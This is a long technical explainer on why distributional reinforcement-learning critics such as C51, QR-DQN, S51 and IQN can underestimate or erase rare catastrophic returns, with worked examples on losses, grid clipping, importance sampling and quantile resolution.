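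Larger batches don't immediately make q stable. From 69 to 167 samples, the median number of catastrophes per batch is one, so q falls from 0.0145 to 0.006. At 168 samples the median rises to two, and q jumps to 0.012.

The bias can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose q is 0.005, half the true value, and the batch size is 32. The true gradient is -110, which would raise q. But 72% of batches contain no catastrophe, so the average sample gradient is about +50, which lowers q further.

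Bellemare and colleagues proved that for every batch size, there are distributions for which the bias of the sample Wasserstein gradient exceeds a fixed constant. They also proved that a deterministic prediction can minimize the sample loss even when the target is random. For a fixed pair of distributions, however, they showed that the Wasserstein-1 gradient becomes correct as the batch grows, under mild conditions. This is compatible with the bias result because, for any batch size m, an outcome with probability near 1/m is hard to learn from batches of that size.

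In deep reinforcement learning, m is usually 1, because a batch of 256 transitions typically comes from 256 different states, each with one sampled target. A bootstrapped target is a whole distribution, but it still comes from one sampled reward and next state. With one sampled return per state, the expected Wasserstein-1 loss in the running example is 110 × (0.01 + 0.98q), which is lowest at q = 0. When there are two possible returns, a critic that minimizes this loss would assign zero probability to any return whose true probability is below one half.

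### Losses with the right minimum

Forward KL doesn't have this problem. The cross-entropy of a batch, -p̂ log q - (1 - p̂) log(1 - q), is linear in p̂, so averaging over batches replaces p̂ with p. The minimum is therefore at q = p for any batch size, including 1.

The Cramér distance between the batch and the critic is 110 × (p̂ - q)², and its average is

$$110\,(p-q)^2+\frac{110\,p(1-p)}{m}$$

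The second term comes from sampling noise and doesn't contain q, so the minimum is again at q = p. Bellemare and colleagues proved that among distances that integrate a power of the gap between two cumulative distribution functions, only the one with the square has unbiased sample gradients. (Quantile regression avoids the bias in a different way, by moving points of fixed probability.)

An unbiased gradient is correct only on average. With m = 1, the noise term in the Cramér loss is 1.089, while dropping the catastrophe adds only 0.011 to the expected loss, so the critic has to average over many samples before the difference is detectable.

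The 2017 experiments agree with the theory, though none measured rare outcomes specifically. In one, the test with returns of 0, 1 and 10 described earlier, the restricted model was trained on the Wasserstein loss with one sample per step. It put most of its probability on 0 and ended further from the target in true Wasserstein distance than the model that minimised forward KL.

Bellemare and colleagues also trained a network to predict a song's year from 90 audio features, giving a probability for each year from 1922 to 2011. The Cramér loss gave the lowest root mean squared error, 8.89 years, and the lowest sample Wasserstein loss. The network trained on the Wasserstein loss itself learned slowly and did significantly worse. Larger batches helped it somewhat, which the researchers thought might come from combining similar songs. Forward KL gave a slightly better likelihood than the Cramér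 loss.

### Forgetting between events

A critic with an unbiased loss can still forget a rare outcome between occurrences. Suppose it stores q directly and updates it after every sample by

$$q \leftarrow q+\eta\,(x-q)$$

where x is 1 if the catastrophe occurred and 0 otherwise, and η is a constant step size. Gradient descent on the Cramér loss takes this form. In the long run q averages p, but it keeps fluctuating, with variance ηp(1 - p)/(2 - η).

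If p is 0.001 and η is 0.01, the standard deviation of q is about 0.0022, more than twice p. Each catastrophe raises q by about 0.01, ten times the true value, and every sample without one then cuts q by 1%. After about 230 such samples, q has fallen below 0.001, so it is too high about a fifth of the time and too low the rest. A run of 1,000 samples without a catastrophe has a probability of 37% and divides q by about 23,000.

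With a smaller step size, the critic averages over more samples. Reducing the standard deviation of its estimate to a tenth of p would require an η of about 0.00002, which averages over roughly 50,000 samples. But the critic would then be slow to respond when the policy changes and the old returns no longer apply.

Critics trained with cross-entropy usually adjust log-odds instead of probabilities, so q falls more slowly between catastrophes. With the same step size, a sample without a catastrophe lowers a q of 0.001 by only about a thousandth of a percent. Adjusting log-odds also slows recovery, because each catastrophe multiplies a small q by only about 1.01. A critic whose q has fallen to one in a million would need almost 700 catastrophes to get back to 0.001. In a neural network, updates for other states can also move q, so neither calculation applies exactly.

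### Sampling bad outcomes more often

Importance sampling draws rare outcomes more often than they naturally occur and weights each draw by its true probability divided by its sampling probability. Suppose the sampler in the running example draws -100 half the time. Each -100 gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each +10 gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted frequency of the catastrophe is still 0.01 on average, but with 100 draws its standard deviation falls from about 0.01 to 0.001.

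Agents with a replay buffer can do something similar when they choose which past experience to train on again. Prioritised replay samples transitions more often if the critic predicted them badly. Stratified replay stores catastrophes separately, so that ordinary experience doesn't push them out of the buffer, and reserves a share of every batch for them. Both methods need the importance weights, because without them a critic trained on batches that are half catastrophes would learn that a catastrophe has a probability of 0.5.

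Computing the weights requires the true probabilities, which a critic is supposed to learn. A simulator avoids this problem because its designer knows how often each condition occurs, even without knowing what return it leads to. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, used this knowledge in a driving game where the agent follows an erratic car. Every 1.5 seconds, the car ahead picks one of five actions, one of which is an emergency brake with probability 0.002. An episode has 20 such choices, so about 4% of episodes contain an emergency brake.

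The CeSoR algorithm learns which conditions tend to precede the worst returns and samples those conditions more often. It draws 20% of each batch from the original distribution, in case the dangerous conditions change as the agent improves. In the driving game, it made turns and emergency brakes more frequent until the average training episode was about as bad as the worst 1% of ordinary ones. The resulting agent kept a safer distance, and its CVaR cost at level 0.01 was 28% lower than the baselines'.

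CeSoR also limits every weight to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, which would distort a critic's probabilities. If half the draws were -100, the limit would raise their weight from 0.02 to 0.2, and the critic would learn a probability of about 0.09 for that outcome instead of 0.01. Overestimating the chance of a bad outcome may do little harm when training a cautious policy.

### When training sees only the worst episodes

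Greenberg and colleagues also analysed the opposite problem, in which an agent learns only from bad episodes. The standard policy-gradient method for CVaR runs a batch of episodes and updates the policy using only the worst fraction α of them. At α = 0.05, it discards 95% of the episodes.

In one maze experiment, an agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route passes a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes, and the guard takes 32 points on average. The short route has the better mean return, but the long route has the better CVaR. During training, the standard method took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was ever among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned from them. In most training steps, the agent had wandered in all of the worst episodes until the step penalty reached its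 limit, so they all had returns of -32 and the gradient was zero.

Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and prove that it can last. If the worst fraction β of returns are all equal and β is larger than α, the probability of escaping it within n training steps is at most n·exp(-2N(β - α)²), where N is the number of episodes per batch. For N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, that probability is below one in ten million over a million steps.

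CeSoR avoids this problem by starting with α = 1, so that every episode counts, and gradually lowering α. In the maze, using this schedule alone led the agent to take the short route, because it made the agent less averse to risk. The agent got stuck when guards were oversampled without the schedule, but found the long route when the two were combined.

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, object that CeSoR needs partial or full control over the environment's randomness. They describe several alternatives that use every episode and don't need this control. One is return capping (Mead et al., 2025), which replaces any return above a cap with the cap and then maximises the mean. The ideal cap is the α-quantile of the best policy's return. In the running example with a safe alternative of 5 and α = 0.1, the cap is 5. The gamble's capped mean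 is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × (-100) = 3.95, which is less than 5, so the agent correctly prefers the safe action.

Luo and Delage's method adds an average of the quantiles below level α to the CVaR objective. This average equals CVaR, so adding it doesn't change the goal, but a Bellman-style update can learn the quantiles from all the data. They report better results than earlier methods on tasks where they could check whether the agent behaved cautiously. These methods let the agent learn more from each sampled episode, but they don't make catastrophes appear more often. If 100 trials of the gamble all return +10, its capped mean is 5 and nothing in the data favors the safe action.

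### Tail-Influence Sampling

An evaluator who can start a simulator from any state and action can also choose where to look for rare outcomes. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for this. Given a fixed policy and a budget of N queries, each of which returns one reward and one next state, the method sets how many queries each state-action pair gets.

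Every query result shifts the estimated CVaR. The influence σ of a pair is the standard deviation of this effect over the possible results, counting every stage of the episode at which the pair can recur. If pair g gets n_g queries, the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate is approximately

$$\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}$$

For a fixed budget, this is smallest when n_g is proportional to σ_g. Jerzy Neyman published this rule for stratified sampling in 1934. In the running example at level 0.1, the gamble has an influence of about 109, while the guaranteed return of 5 has none, so all the queries should go to the gamble.

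The influences depend on the probabilities the evaluator is trying to find, so Tail-Influence Sampling (TIS) estimates them first. It uses part of the budget for a pilot with the same number of queries for every pair, and fits a model of rewards and transitions to the results. From this model it calculates return distributions on a fixed grid, the cutoff of the tail, and how much each pilot result affects the CVaR. It then divides most of the remaining queries among the pairs in proportion to the estimated influences, and a small share evenly. The final estimate uses only the queries made after the pilot.

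The pilot can miss an important rare outcome. With 40 queries per pair, it misses a 1% outcome with probability 0.67. In the running example, every sampled outcome would then be +10, so the gamble's estimated influence would be zero and there would be no reason to query it again. Bourigault and colleagues therefore added an "anchored" version, which averages the influence-based shares with shares based on how often the policy visits each pair. As the budget grows, the anchored version's mean squared error is at most twice that of the ideal allocation.

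The table gives the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate at level 0.1, divided by the error from querying every pair equally often, so values below 1 are improvements. Complete runs are whole episodes played from the start, with the same total sampling budget.

| Test | Queries per pair | TIS | Anchored TIS | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pairs, one with all the influence | 400 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 1.18 |
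| Ten pairs with equal influence | 400 | 4.30 | 1.52 | 0.95 |
| CliffWalking, a slippery grid beside a cliff | 400 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.037 |
| Seasonal inventory | 1,200 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 2.22 |
| Exam questions, Qwen3-4B | 400 | 1.38 | 0.057 | 0.074 |
| Exam questions, GLM-4-32B | 400 | 1.77 | 0.065 | 0.069 |

In the test with equal influence, each pair had a 1% chance of the worst reward. The pilot had a 36% chance of missing that reward for any given pair, and the pairs where it did then got too few queries. The TIS estimate was four times worse than the estimate from dividing the budget evenly.

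In the exam tests, a language model answered a multiple-choice question and then reviewed its answer five times, and the return depended on its accuracy and confidence. Bourigault and colleagues fixed the response probabilities in advance so they could calculate the exact CVaR. Plain TIS did worse than equal sampling for two of the six models, while the anchored version greatly reduced the error for all six.

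They also proved that targeting the tail sometimes has no advantage over targeting the mean. If the probability of getting less than the maximum return is below α, the worst fraction α contains every bad outcome and some of the best ones, so CVaR is a rescaled mean. The running example meets this condition at level 0.1, where CVaR is (8.9 - 0.9 × 10)/0.1 = -1. In tests on questions about financial reports, where errors were often this rare, combining visit-based shares with influence on the mean gave clearly lower error than anchored TIS in 15 of 16 settings. Anchored TIS was clearly better on 17 of 18 inventory problems.

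The theory behind TIS holds for a fixed problem as the budget grows, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy at a given budget if the rare outcome becomes rarer. TIS also estimates the CVaR of one fixed policy on a small, discrete problem, which is easier than training a neural critic to predict rare returns throughout a large environment.

### When the event is absent from the data

Importance weights, replay priorities and influence scores, like ranking and capping, act only on outcomes in the data. If the -100 outcome never occurred, its weighted count is zero whatever the weight.

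A sample of 100 returns without a catastrophe rules out, at 95% confidence, only catastrophe probabilities above about 3%. If the true probability were 3%, the gamble's CVaR at level 0.1 would be -23, but the estimate from the sample would be +10. The -23 also assumes that a catastrophe gives a return of -100, which can't be learned from a sample containing only +10s.

Controlling a simulator helps only with hazards that someone has built into it. Greenberg and colleagues could oversample emergency braking because it was one of the five actions of the car ahead. A good policy can also make the data less informative. Once their agent had learned to avoid the guarded route in the maze, the guard's penalty no longer affected its returns, and the sampler drifted back to sampling ordinary conditions. A critic trained only on this later experience would have no new evidence about the penalty.

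Any probability for an outcome that never occurred has to come from an assumption, such as a minimum probability for a known hazard. Extreme value theory extrapolates from moderately bad outcomes to worse ones, but the running example has no moderately bad outcomes, because every return other than the catastrophe is +10.

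## Critics with fixed outcome grids

Even when a catastrophe occurs in the data, the critic can represent it only as probabilities on a fixed set of returns. C51 uses 51 returns evenly spaced from -10 to 10, so neighbouring grid points are 0.4 apart. For each action, a neural network outputs 51 logits, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Bellemare and colleagues chose the range in preliminary experiments on five Atari games. Scores on those games kept rising as they added grid points.

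### One C51 update

After the agent takes an action, receives a reward r and reaches a new state, C51 updates its prediction for that action in five steps.

1. It picks the action with the highest predicted mean in the new state and looks up the 51 probabilities for it. These come from a frozen, slightly older copy of the network, so that the target doesn't move with every gradient step.
2. It multiplies each grid return by γ and adds r.
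3. It clips the results to the range, so anything below -10 becomes -10 and anything above 10 becomes 10.
4. It splits the probability of each result between the two nearest grid points, with the larger share going to the nearer one.
5. It adds up the shares at each grid point, which gives the target distribution P, and takes a gradient step on the cross-entropy between P and its prediction Q.

With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, for example, the grid return 5.2 becomes 5.68. This is a fifth of the way from 5.6 to 6.0, so 5.6 gets 80% of the probability and 6.0 gets 20%.

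Without the split, the forward KL loss would be infinite, because most of the shifted returns fall between grid points, where Q has no probability. Bellemare and colleagues introduced the splitting rule as a heuristic, but *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* showed that it produces the grid distribution with the smallest Cramér distance to the shifted one. The rule sets the cumulative probability at each grid point to the average of the shifted distribution's cumulative probability between that point and the next.

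C51 therefore uses the Cramér distance to fit the target to the grid and forward KL to fit the prediction to the projected target. Only the projection depends on the distance between returns. The forward KL step, implemented as a cross-entropy loss, treats the 51 grid points as unordered labels, as in image classification.

If the last step also minimised the Cramér distance, the whole procedure would be equivalent to minimising the Cramér distance to the original target. The 2018 analysis proves this with a version of Pythagoras's theorem, in which the projection error and the prediction error add up to the total error. Forward KL has no such relation to the projection, which is one reason C51's convergence was hard to prove.

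### What clipping does to the running example

The running example has a return of -100, which is below the original grid's minimum of -10. C51 records it as -10 and keeps its probability of 0.01. The critic's mean is then 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (-10) = 9.8 instead of 8.9. Its CVaR is -10 instead of -100 at level 0.01, and 8 instead of -1 at level 0.1. The critic therefore passes the test of probability but fails the test of severity. With a safe alternative of 5, it also fails the test of choice under CVaR at level 0.1, because 8 is above 5 and the correct value of -1 is below it.

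Clipping can also make an agent that only maximises the mean choose the wrong action. If the safe action always returned 9.5, it would be better than the gamble, whose true mean is 8.9, but the agent would choose the gamble because its clipped mean is 9.8.

Returns of -10 and -10,000 look the same on this grid, so further training cannot separate them. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledged that the range makes all returns beyond the same end equivalent, and presented this as a way for designers to build in assumptions about a problem. They were surprised that similar clipping in DQN, an earlier agent that predicts only the mean, made scores worse in most games. *Flow Models for Unbounded and Geometry-Aware Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Alami C., Kaddah and colleagues, 2025) lists the bounded range among C51's limitations and replaces the grid with a learned density.

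### Widening the grid

One remedy is to widen the grid to run from -100 to 10, but its 51 points would then be 2.2 apart instead of 0.4. Keeping them 0.4 apart would take 276 points, and extending the grid at the same spacing to include a catastrophe at -1,090 would take 2,751.

The steps don't have to be the same size, however, because the splitting rule works for any increasing list of returns. A designer could keep the original 51 points and add nine more at -20, -30 and so on down to -100. The table shows how each grid stores the gamble and the certain return of 5.

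| Grid | Points | Gamble's CVaR at 0.01 | Gamble's CVaR at 0.1 | Certain return of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -10 to 10, steps of 0.4 | 51 | -10 | 8 | 4.8 or 5.2, equally likely |
| -100 to 10, steps of 2.2 | 51 | -100 | -1 | 3.4 (27%) or 5.6 (73%) |
| -100 to 10, steps of 0.4 | 276 | -100 | -1 | 4.8 or 5.2, equally likely |
| -100 to -10 in steps of 10, then steps of 0.4 | 60 | -100 | -1 | 4.8 or 5.2, equally likely |

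The uneven grid loses very little in the tail. If an update moves the catastrophe to -89, as in the two-state example, the grid splits its 0.01 probability into 0.009 at -90 and 0.001 at -80, which keeps the average return of the catastrophe at -89. But the designer has to know roughly how bad the worst return can be.

### Probability in the tail that isn't real

On the wide 51-point grid, a return of exactly 5 turns into a gamble between 3.4 and 5.6. The mean of that gamble is still 5, because the shares depend on how close each grid point is. The variance, however, rises from 0 to 0.96. For an outcome y between grid points l and u, the split adds a variance of

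$$(y-l)(u-y)$$

which is largest halfway between them. The maximum is 0.04 with steps of 0.4, and 1.21 with steps of 2.2.

The added variance puts probability on returns that can't happen. If a safety limit allowed at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of a return below 4, the safe action would be rejected under the wide grid, which gives 3.4 a probability of 27%. Splitting an outcome between grid points on either side of it keeps the mean but adds spread, which can lower CVaR but never raise it, so wide steps make the critic too pessimistic. Clipping at the bottom of the range can instead raise CVaR, so a grid that doesn't extend low enough makes the critic too optimistic.

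The effect is visible in trained agents. Atari games are nearly deterministic, so Bellemare and colleagues expected C51 to concentrate its probability on one or two returns. Many of its predictions looked like bell curves instead, which they attributed to the grid, because every update shifts the distribution and splits it between grid points again. When a C51 critic gives a bad return a probability of 1%, some or all of that probability may come from this spreading.

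Rounding each outcome to the nearest grid point would avoid the spread but shift the mean, since a guaranteed outcome of 5 would become 5.6. Preserving the mean matters more to C51 than avoiding the spread. The 2018 analysis proves that a simplified version of the algorithm, with a separate table entry for each state and action, finds the best policy if that policy is unique and every target stays within the grid. The proof relies on the projection preserving the mean, so it wouldn't work with rounding.

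The same analysis bounds how far the grid can distort the final predictions. If all returns lie within the range, repeated exact updates settle on predictions whose Cramér distance from the truth is at most

$$\frac{\Delta z}{1-\gamma}$$

where Δz is the largest step in the grid. With steps of 0.4 and γ = 0.9, this is 4. Leaving the -100 out of the running example altogether adds only 0.011 to the Cramér distance, so the bound allows a critic to lose the catastrophe hundreds of times over. Bringing it down to 0.011 would require steps of 0.0011, or about 100,000 grid points between -100 and 10.

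Returns outside the grid's range add 2q²δ to Δz in the bound, where q is the largest probability that any return distribution places outside the grid and δ is the farthest that a return can lie beyond it. For the original grid and the running example, this term is 2 × 0.01² × 90 = 0.018, which is small compared with the step of 0.4. These are worst-case bounds, and the real error is usually much smaller, but they do not guarantee that a rare outcome is preserved.

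### How a lost grid point recovers

A critic whose grid includes a point at -100 can still assign that point almost no probability, for example after a long run of samples without a catastrophe. Whether that probability recovers depends on the loss and the softmax.

Let P_i and Q_i be the target and predicted probabilities at grid point i, and θ_i its logit. Raising one logit raises the probability of its own point and lowers all the others in proportion to their size:

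$$\frac{\partial Q_j}{\partial \theta_i}=Q_j\,(\mathbf{1}_{i=j}-Q_i)$$

Here the indicator is 1 if i and j are the same point and 0 otherwise. The cross-entropy is -Σ P_j log Q_j, and differentiating the logarithm divides by Q_j, which cancels the Q_j in the softmax derivative. What remains is the forward KL push from earlier, with the opposite sign because gradient descent moves against the gradient:

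$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}{\partial\theta_i}=Q_i-P_i$$

For the Cramér distance, nothing cancels. Adding probability at point i raises the cumulative probability at that point and every higher one, so on an evenly spaced grid with K points the derivative with respect to Q_i is

$$G_i=2\,\Delta z\sum_{m=i}^{K-1}\bigl(F_Q(z_m)-F_P(z_m)\bigr)$$

and the derivative with respect to the logit is

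$$\frac{\partial\,\ell_2^2(P,Q)}{\partial\theta_i}=Q_i\Bigl(G_i-\sum_j Q_jG_j\Bigr)$$

The factor Q_i in front makes the gradient vanish as the predicted probability approaches zero, as it did for reverse KL. In the running example, suppose the critic assigns probability q to -100 and 1 - q to +10. The Cramér gradient on the logit of -100 is 220(q - 0.01)q(1 - q). The table compares how much one step of gradient descent raises that logit, leaving out the step size.

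| Predicted probability of -100 | Forward KL | Cramér distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0055 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.00022 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.0000022 |

When the critic gives a rare outcome a probability of 0.005, half the true value, forward KL and the Cramér distance produce gradients of about the same size. At a probability of one in a million, the forward KL gradient is twice as large as before, and the Cramér gradient is about 2,500 times smaller. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, raising the probability from one in a million back to 0.005 takes about 4,600 steps under forward KL and about 2.3 million under the Cramér distance.

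A larger step size isn't a practical fix. If the critic gave the catastrophe a probability of 0.5, the Cramér gradient would be about 27, so even a step size of 0.1 would change the logit by 2.7 in one step.

Forward KL ignores the distance between returns, but it is the better loss for a softmax critic whose probability for a catastrophe has fallen almost to zero. The training data must still include catastrophes, and the step counts are only a guide for a neural network.

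### Dropping the softmax

The factor Q_i comes from the softmax, so another option is to remove the softmax. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (Bellemare, Le Roux and colleagues, 2019) does this in an agent called S51. Its network outputs 51 numbers directly and is trained on a version of the Cramér distance, with a penalty if the outputs don't sum to 1. Individual outputs can be negative.

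Without the softmax, a grid point with zero probability gets the full gradient G_i. The loss also depends on distance again, so misplacing probability across the full width of a 51-point grid raises it 50 times as much as misplacing it by one step. However, small probabilities are harder to produce. A softmax outputs a number near zero for any sufficiently negative logit, while a direct output must itself be close to zero and can err in either direction.

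The researchers saw this in trained S51 agents, which spread small amounts of probability over almost all returns and often gave negative probabilities to returns that couldn't occur. In Space Invaders, S51 gave returns near 0 small positive and negative probabilities that cancelled out. The cancellation does little harm to the mean, but a one-in-a-hundred catastrophe would be hard to distinguish from the noise. CVaR isn't well defined when the cumulative probability can fall as the return rises.

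S51 outscored DQN, and it matched C51 in three of the five games tested but not overall. Bellemare and colleagues also proved that the S51 approach converges for a fixed policy when the outputs are linear functions of given features. But their bound on the error in the mean was worse than the known bound for a method that predicts only the mean. They concluded that a better-behaved loss can't fully explain C51's success.

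Later work has proposed other explanations for why distributional agents learn better. *How Does Return Distribution in Distributional Reinforcement Learning Help Optimization?* (2022) points to the smoothness of the categorical loss, which keeps gradients stable. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Benefits of Categorical Distributional Loss*, split the loss into parts and attribute the gains to one that acts as an entropy regulariser and uses information in the return distribution beyond its mean. An agent can benefit in either way without learning an accurate tail.

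In the original C51 results, the agent did especially well in games with sparse rewards, such as Venture and Private Eye. Bellemare and colleagues suggested that return distributions are better at propagating rare events, but their evidence was the game scores, and they didn't compare the predicted probabilities with how often the events happened.

### Convergence with the KL loss

The 2018 analysis proved convergence only for a simplified update, which moves the stored probabilities part of the way towards the projected target. It left open whether the KL gradient step that C51 uses converges. The two updates differ most where the predicted probability Q is small. Suppose the target probability is 0.01 and the prediction is almost zero. Mixing in the target with a weight of 0.1 raises the prediction to about 0.001 in one step. A KL step of size 0.1 raises the logit by only 0.001, which increases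 the prediction by about 0.1% of its current value.

In *Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, Kastner, Rowland and colleagues (2025) addressed the open question by proving that a version of the KL algorithm converges if it multiplies the gradient by a suitable matrix, called a preconditioner, before each step. For several ways of setting the learning rate, they also derived the asymptotic variance of the estimated probabilities, which is how much the estimates still vary between training runs near the end of learning.

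Kastner and colleagues use this analysis and their experiments with KL losses to give practical advice on how to change the learning rate when the number of grid points changes, and on how the number and placement of the points affect the error. Designers who widen a grid to include a catastrophe have to choose both the points and the learning rate. The convergence proof doesn't cover the plain gradient step, so C51 in its usual form still has no convergence guarantee. A convergence proof wouldn't fix clipping either, because the algorithm would converge to a prediction of -10.

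### Smoothed targets

Many newer agents use a grid and a cross-entropy loss only to estimate the mean return, because large networks tend to learn it better with a classification loss than with squared error. The best-known method is HL-Gauss, a form of the histogram loss that Imani and White proposed in 2018. It centres a Gaussian on a single target number and gives each grid point the probability mass nearest to it. The network learns these probabilities with cross-entropy, and the agent uses the mean of the predicted distribution.

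An HL-Gauss critic outputs a histogram like C51's, but it normally passes back only the mean from the next state, while C51 passes back the whole distribution. In the two-state example, the critic at B trains on the final rewards, so it can learn a small bump of probability near -100. At A, its target is 1 + 0.9 × 8.9 = 9.01, and the histogram becomes a narrow bell curve around 9. The possible return of -89 is lost after one step, even though the mean is correct. Any CVaR computed from the histogram at A would reflect the width of the Gaussian that the designer chose.

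Smoothing does less damage if the agent applies it to complete sampled returns, because the targets then include the catastrophic return. Suppose the grid has steps of 2.2 and extends somewhat beyond -100 and 10, and the Gaussian's standard deviation is three quarters of a step. Smoothing then spreads the 0.01 of probability at -100 over nearby points, leaving about 0.005 at -100 and putting 0.0023 on each neighbour and 0.0002 on the next point out on each side. The total is still 0.01, and CVaR at level 0.01 is still about -100. At level 0.001, CVaR falls to about -103, because the worst tenth of that probability now lies below -100.

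Smoothing obscures a rare outcome more when it is closer to the common one. The same Gaussian also spreads the 0.99 probability at +10, putting about 0.022 on 5.6, two grid steps down. If the true distribution had an outcome at 5.6 with probability 0.01, the smoothing alone would add more than twice that probability there, and the histogram would have no separate peak at 5.6.

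## Critics made of quantiles or particles

QR-DQN doesn't need C51's fixed range of returns, because it represents the distribution with N movable points, each with probability 1/N. A point can move to -100 or to -10,000, so no return is clipped. But QR-DQN can only assign probability in multiples of 1/N, so it can't match the probability of an outcome rarer than that.

### Quantile regression

QR-DQN positions its points by quantile regression, a method of estimating quantiles from samples that is more common in economics than in machine learning. For a sampled return z and an estimate θ of the τ-quantile, the loss is

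$$\rho_\tau(z-\theta)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(z-\theta) & \text{if } z\ge\theta\\ (1-\tau)\,(\theta-z) & \text{if } z<\theta\end{cases}$$

At level 0.0025, a sample above the estimate costs 0.0025 per unit of distance, and a sample below it costs 0.9975. (The sentence in which Dabney and colleagues introduce this loss has the two weights the wrong way round, but their formula is correct.) One step of gradient descent with step size η gives

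$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\,\bigl(\tau-\mathbf{1}_{z<\theta}\bigr)$$

A sample above the estimate θ raises it by ητ, and a sample below lowers it by η(1 - τ). These steps cancel on average when a fraction τ of the samples falls below θ, so θ settles at the τ-quantile. The gradient from a single sample is correct on average, so quantile regression avoids the bias that makes a sampled Wasserstein loss erase rare outcomes.

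The size of a step doesn't depend on how far away the sample is. Suppose the estimate for level 0.0025 starts just below +10 in the running example, and η is 0.1. In 100 typical samples, 99 raise the estimate by 0.00025 each and the one sample of -100 lowers it by about 0.1, so the estimate falls by about 0.075 overall. It reaches -100 after about 147,000 samples. If the catastrophe were at -1,090 instead, reaching it would take ten times as long.

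### The best fit with N equal points

In the Wasserstein-1 distance, point i stands for the slice of levels from (i - 1)/N to i/N, at a cost of

$$\int_{(i-1)/N}^{i/N}\bigl|F^{-1}(u)-\theta_i\bigr|\,du$$

Raising θ_i slightly brings it closer to the returns above it in its slice and further from those below. The average distance is smallest when half the slice lies on each side of θ_i, which puts θ_i at the quantile for the slice's midpoint, (2i - 1)/(2N). Quantile regression at these N levels therefore finds the N-point distribution with the smallest Wasserstein-1 distance to the true return distribution.

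Dabney and colleagues proved that minimising the Wasserstein distance between a batch of samples and N points with fixed, equal probabilities still gives a biased estimate. In their proof, a batch that misses the lowest outcome puts the lowest point too high, and no other batch puts it too low, so the errors don't cancel out.

QR-DQN uses 200 points per action, a number Dabney and colleagues chose after also trying 10, 50 and 100. For each update, the agent builds 200 targets from the next state as C51 does, but without clipping or splitting them. It then compares each of its 200 current predictions with every target, using the loss for that prediction's quantile level.

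Comparing all pairs matters when the next state is random. Suppose the next state has a 0.99 probability of being one that always returns +10 and a 0.01 probability of being one that always returns -100. Averaging the two states' quantile functions level by level, weighted by these probabilities, would give 8.9 at every level, which preserves the mean but loses the -100 outcome. Théate, Wehenkel and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, warned about this averaging and attributed it to QR-DQN and its successors. However, the all-pairs quantile loss is minimized at the quantiles of the mixture, so it doesn't average the two returns together.

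### The resolution floor

A catastrophe with probability p and a return of -100 occupies the quantile levels from 0 to p. The critic places one point at -100 for each midpoint in that interval, which gives Np points, rounded to the nearest whole number. The smallest nonzero probability it can represent is 1/N, its resolution floor, and the quantile loss drops the catastrophe when p is below 1/(2N).

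With 51 quantiles, the lowest midpoint is 1/102, or about 0.0098. A catastrophe with probability 0.01 is just above that midpoint and gets one point, so the critic gives it a probability of 1/51, nearly double the true value. If the probability is 0.009 instead, the catastrophe gets no point and the critic gives it zero probability.

| Quantiles | Lowest midpoint | p = 0.01 | p = 0.009 | p = 0.003 | p = 0.001 |
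|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0156 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 | 0.0098 | 0.0196 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The last four columns give the probability that a perfectly trained critic assigns to the catastrophe. With 200 quantiles, the critic represents the running example exactly, by placing two points at -100. It assigns probability 0.005 to a catastrophe whose true probability is 0.003, and zero probability to any catastrophe rarer than 0.0025. If p falls exactly on a quantile midpoint, the loss is the same wherever that quantile's point lies between -100 and +10, so the predicted severity is arbitrary.

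A small difference in p can reverse the agent's decision. With 51 quantiles and p = 0.01, the critic's CVaR at level 0.1 is -11.6, while the true value is -1. With p = 0.009, the critic's CVaR is +10, while the true value is 0.1. If the alternative is a certain return of 5, the agent correctly refuses the gamble at p = 0.01 but wrongly accepts it at p = 0.009.

Haußmann and Kandemir (2026) show in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the smallest positive probability any critic with M equally weighted points can give an event is 1/M, however it learns the points' positions. If an event's true probability is below 1/(2M), the critic therefore gives it either zero or more than twice its true probability.

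They also prove that such a critic must get CVaR badly wrong for some distributions. Suppose the critic has 200 equally weighted points, and a catastrophe with a return of -100 has probability 0.001. The true CVaR is -100 at level 0.001 and -12 at level 0.005. The critic's worst point has probability 0.005, so it alone determines the predicted CVaR at both levels. Placing that point at -56 minimizes the larger of the two errors, but both predictions are still off by 44. A similar problem arises when a safety limit caps the probability of catastrophe. If the critic has no point at -100, the predicted probability is zero and the action passes even a limit of one in 10,000. A single point there raises the prediction to 0.005, so the action fails a limit of one in 250 that it actually meets.

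### Sampled and learned levels

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, made the quantile level an input to the network. Their agent, IQN, draws new levels uniformly between 0 and 1 at every update and trains the network's output at each one. The network learns a continuous quantile function, whose accuracy depends on network size and the amount of training rather than on a fixed number of points. In principle, IQN can therefore represent a catastrophic outcome of any probability.

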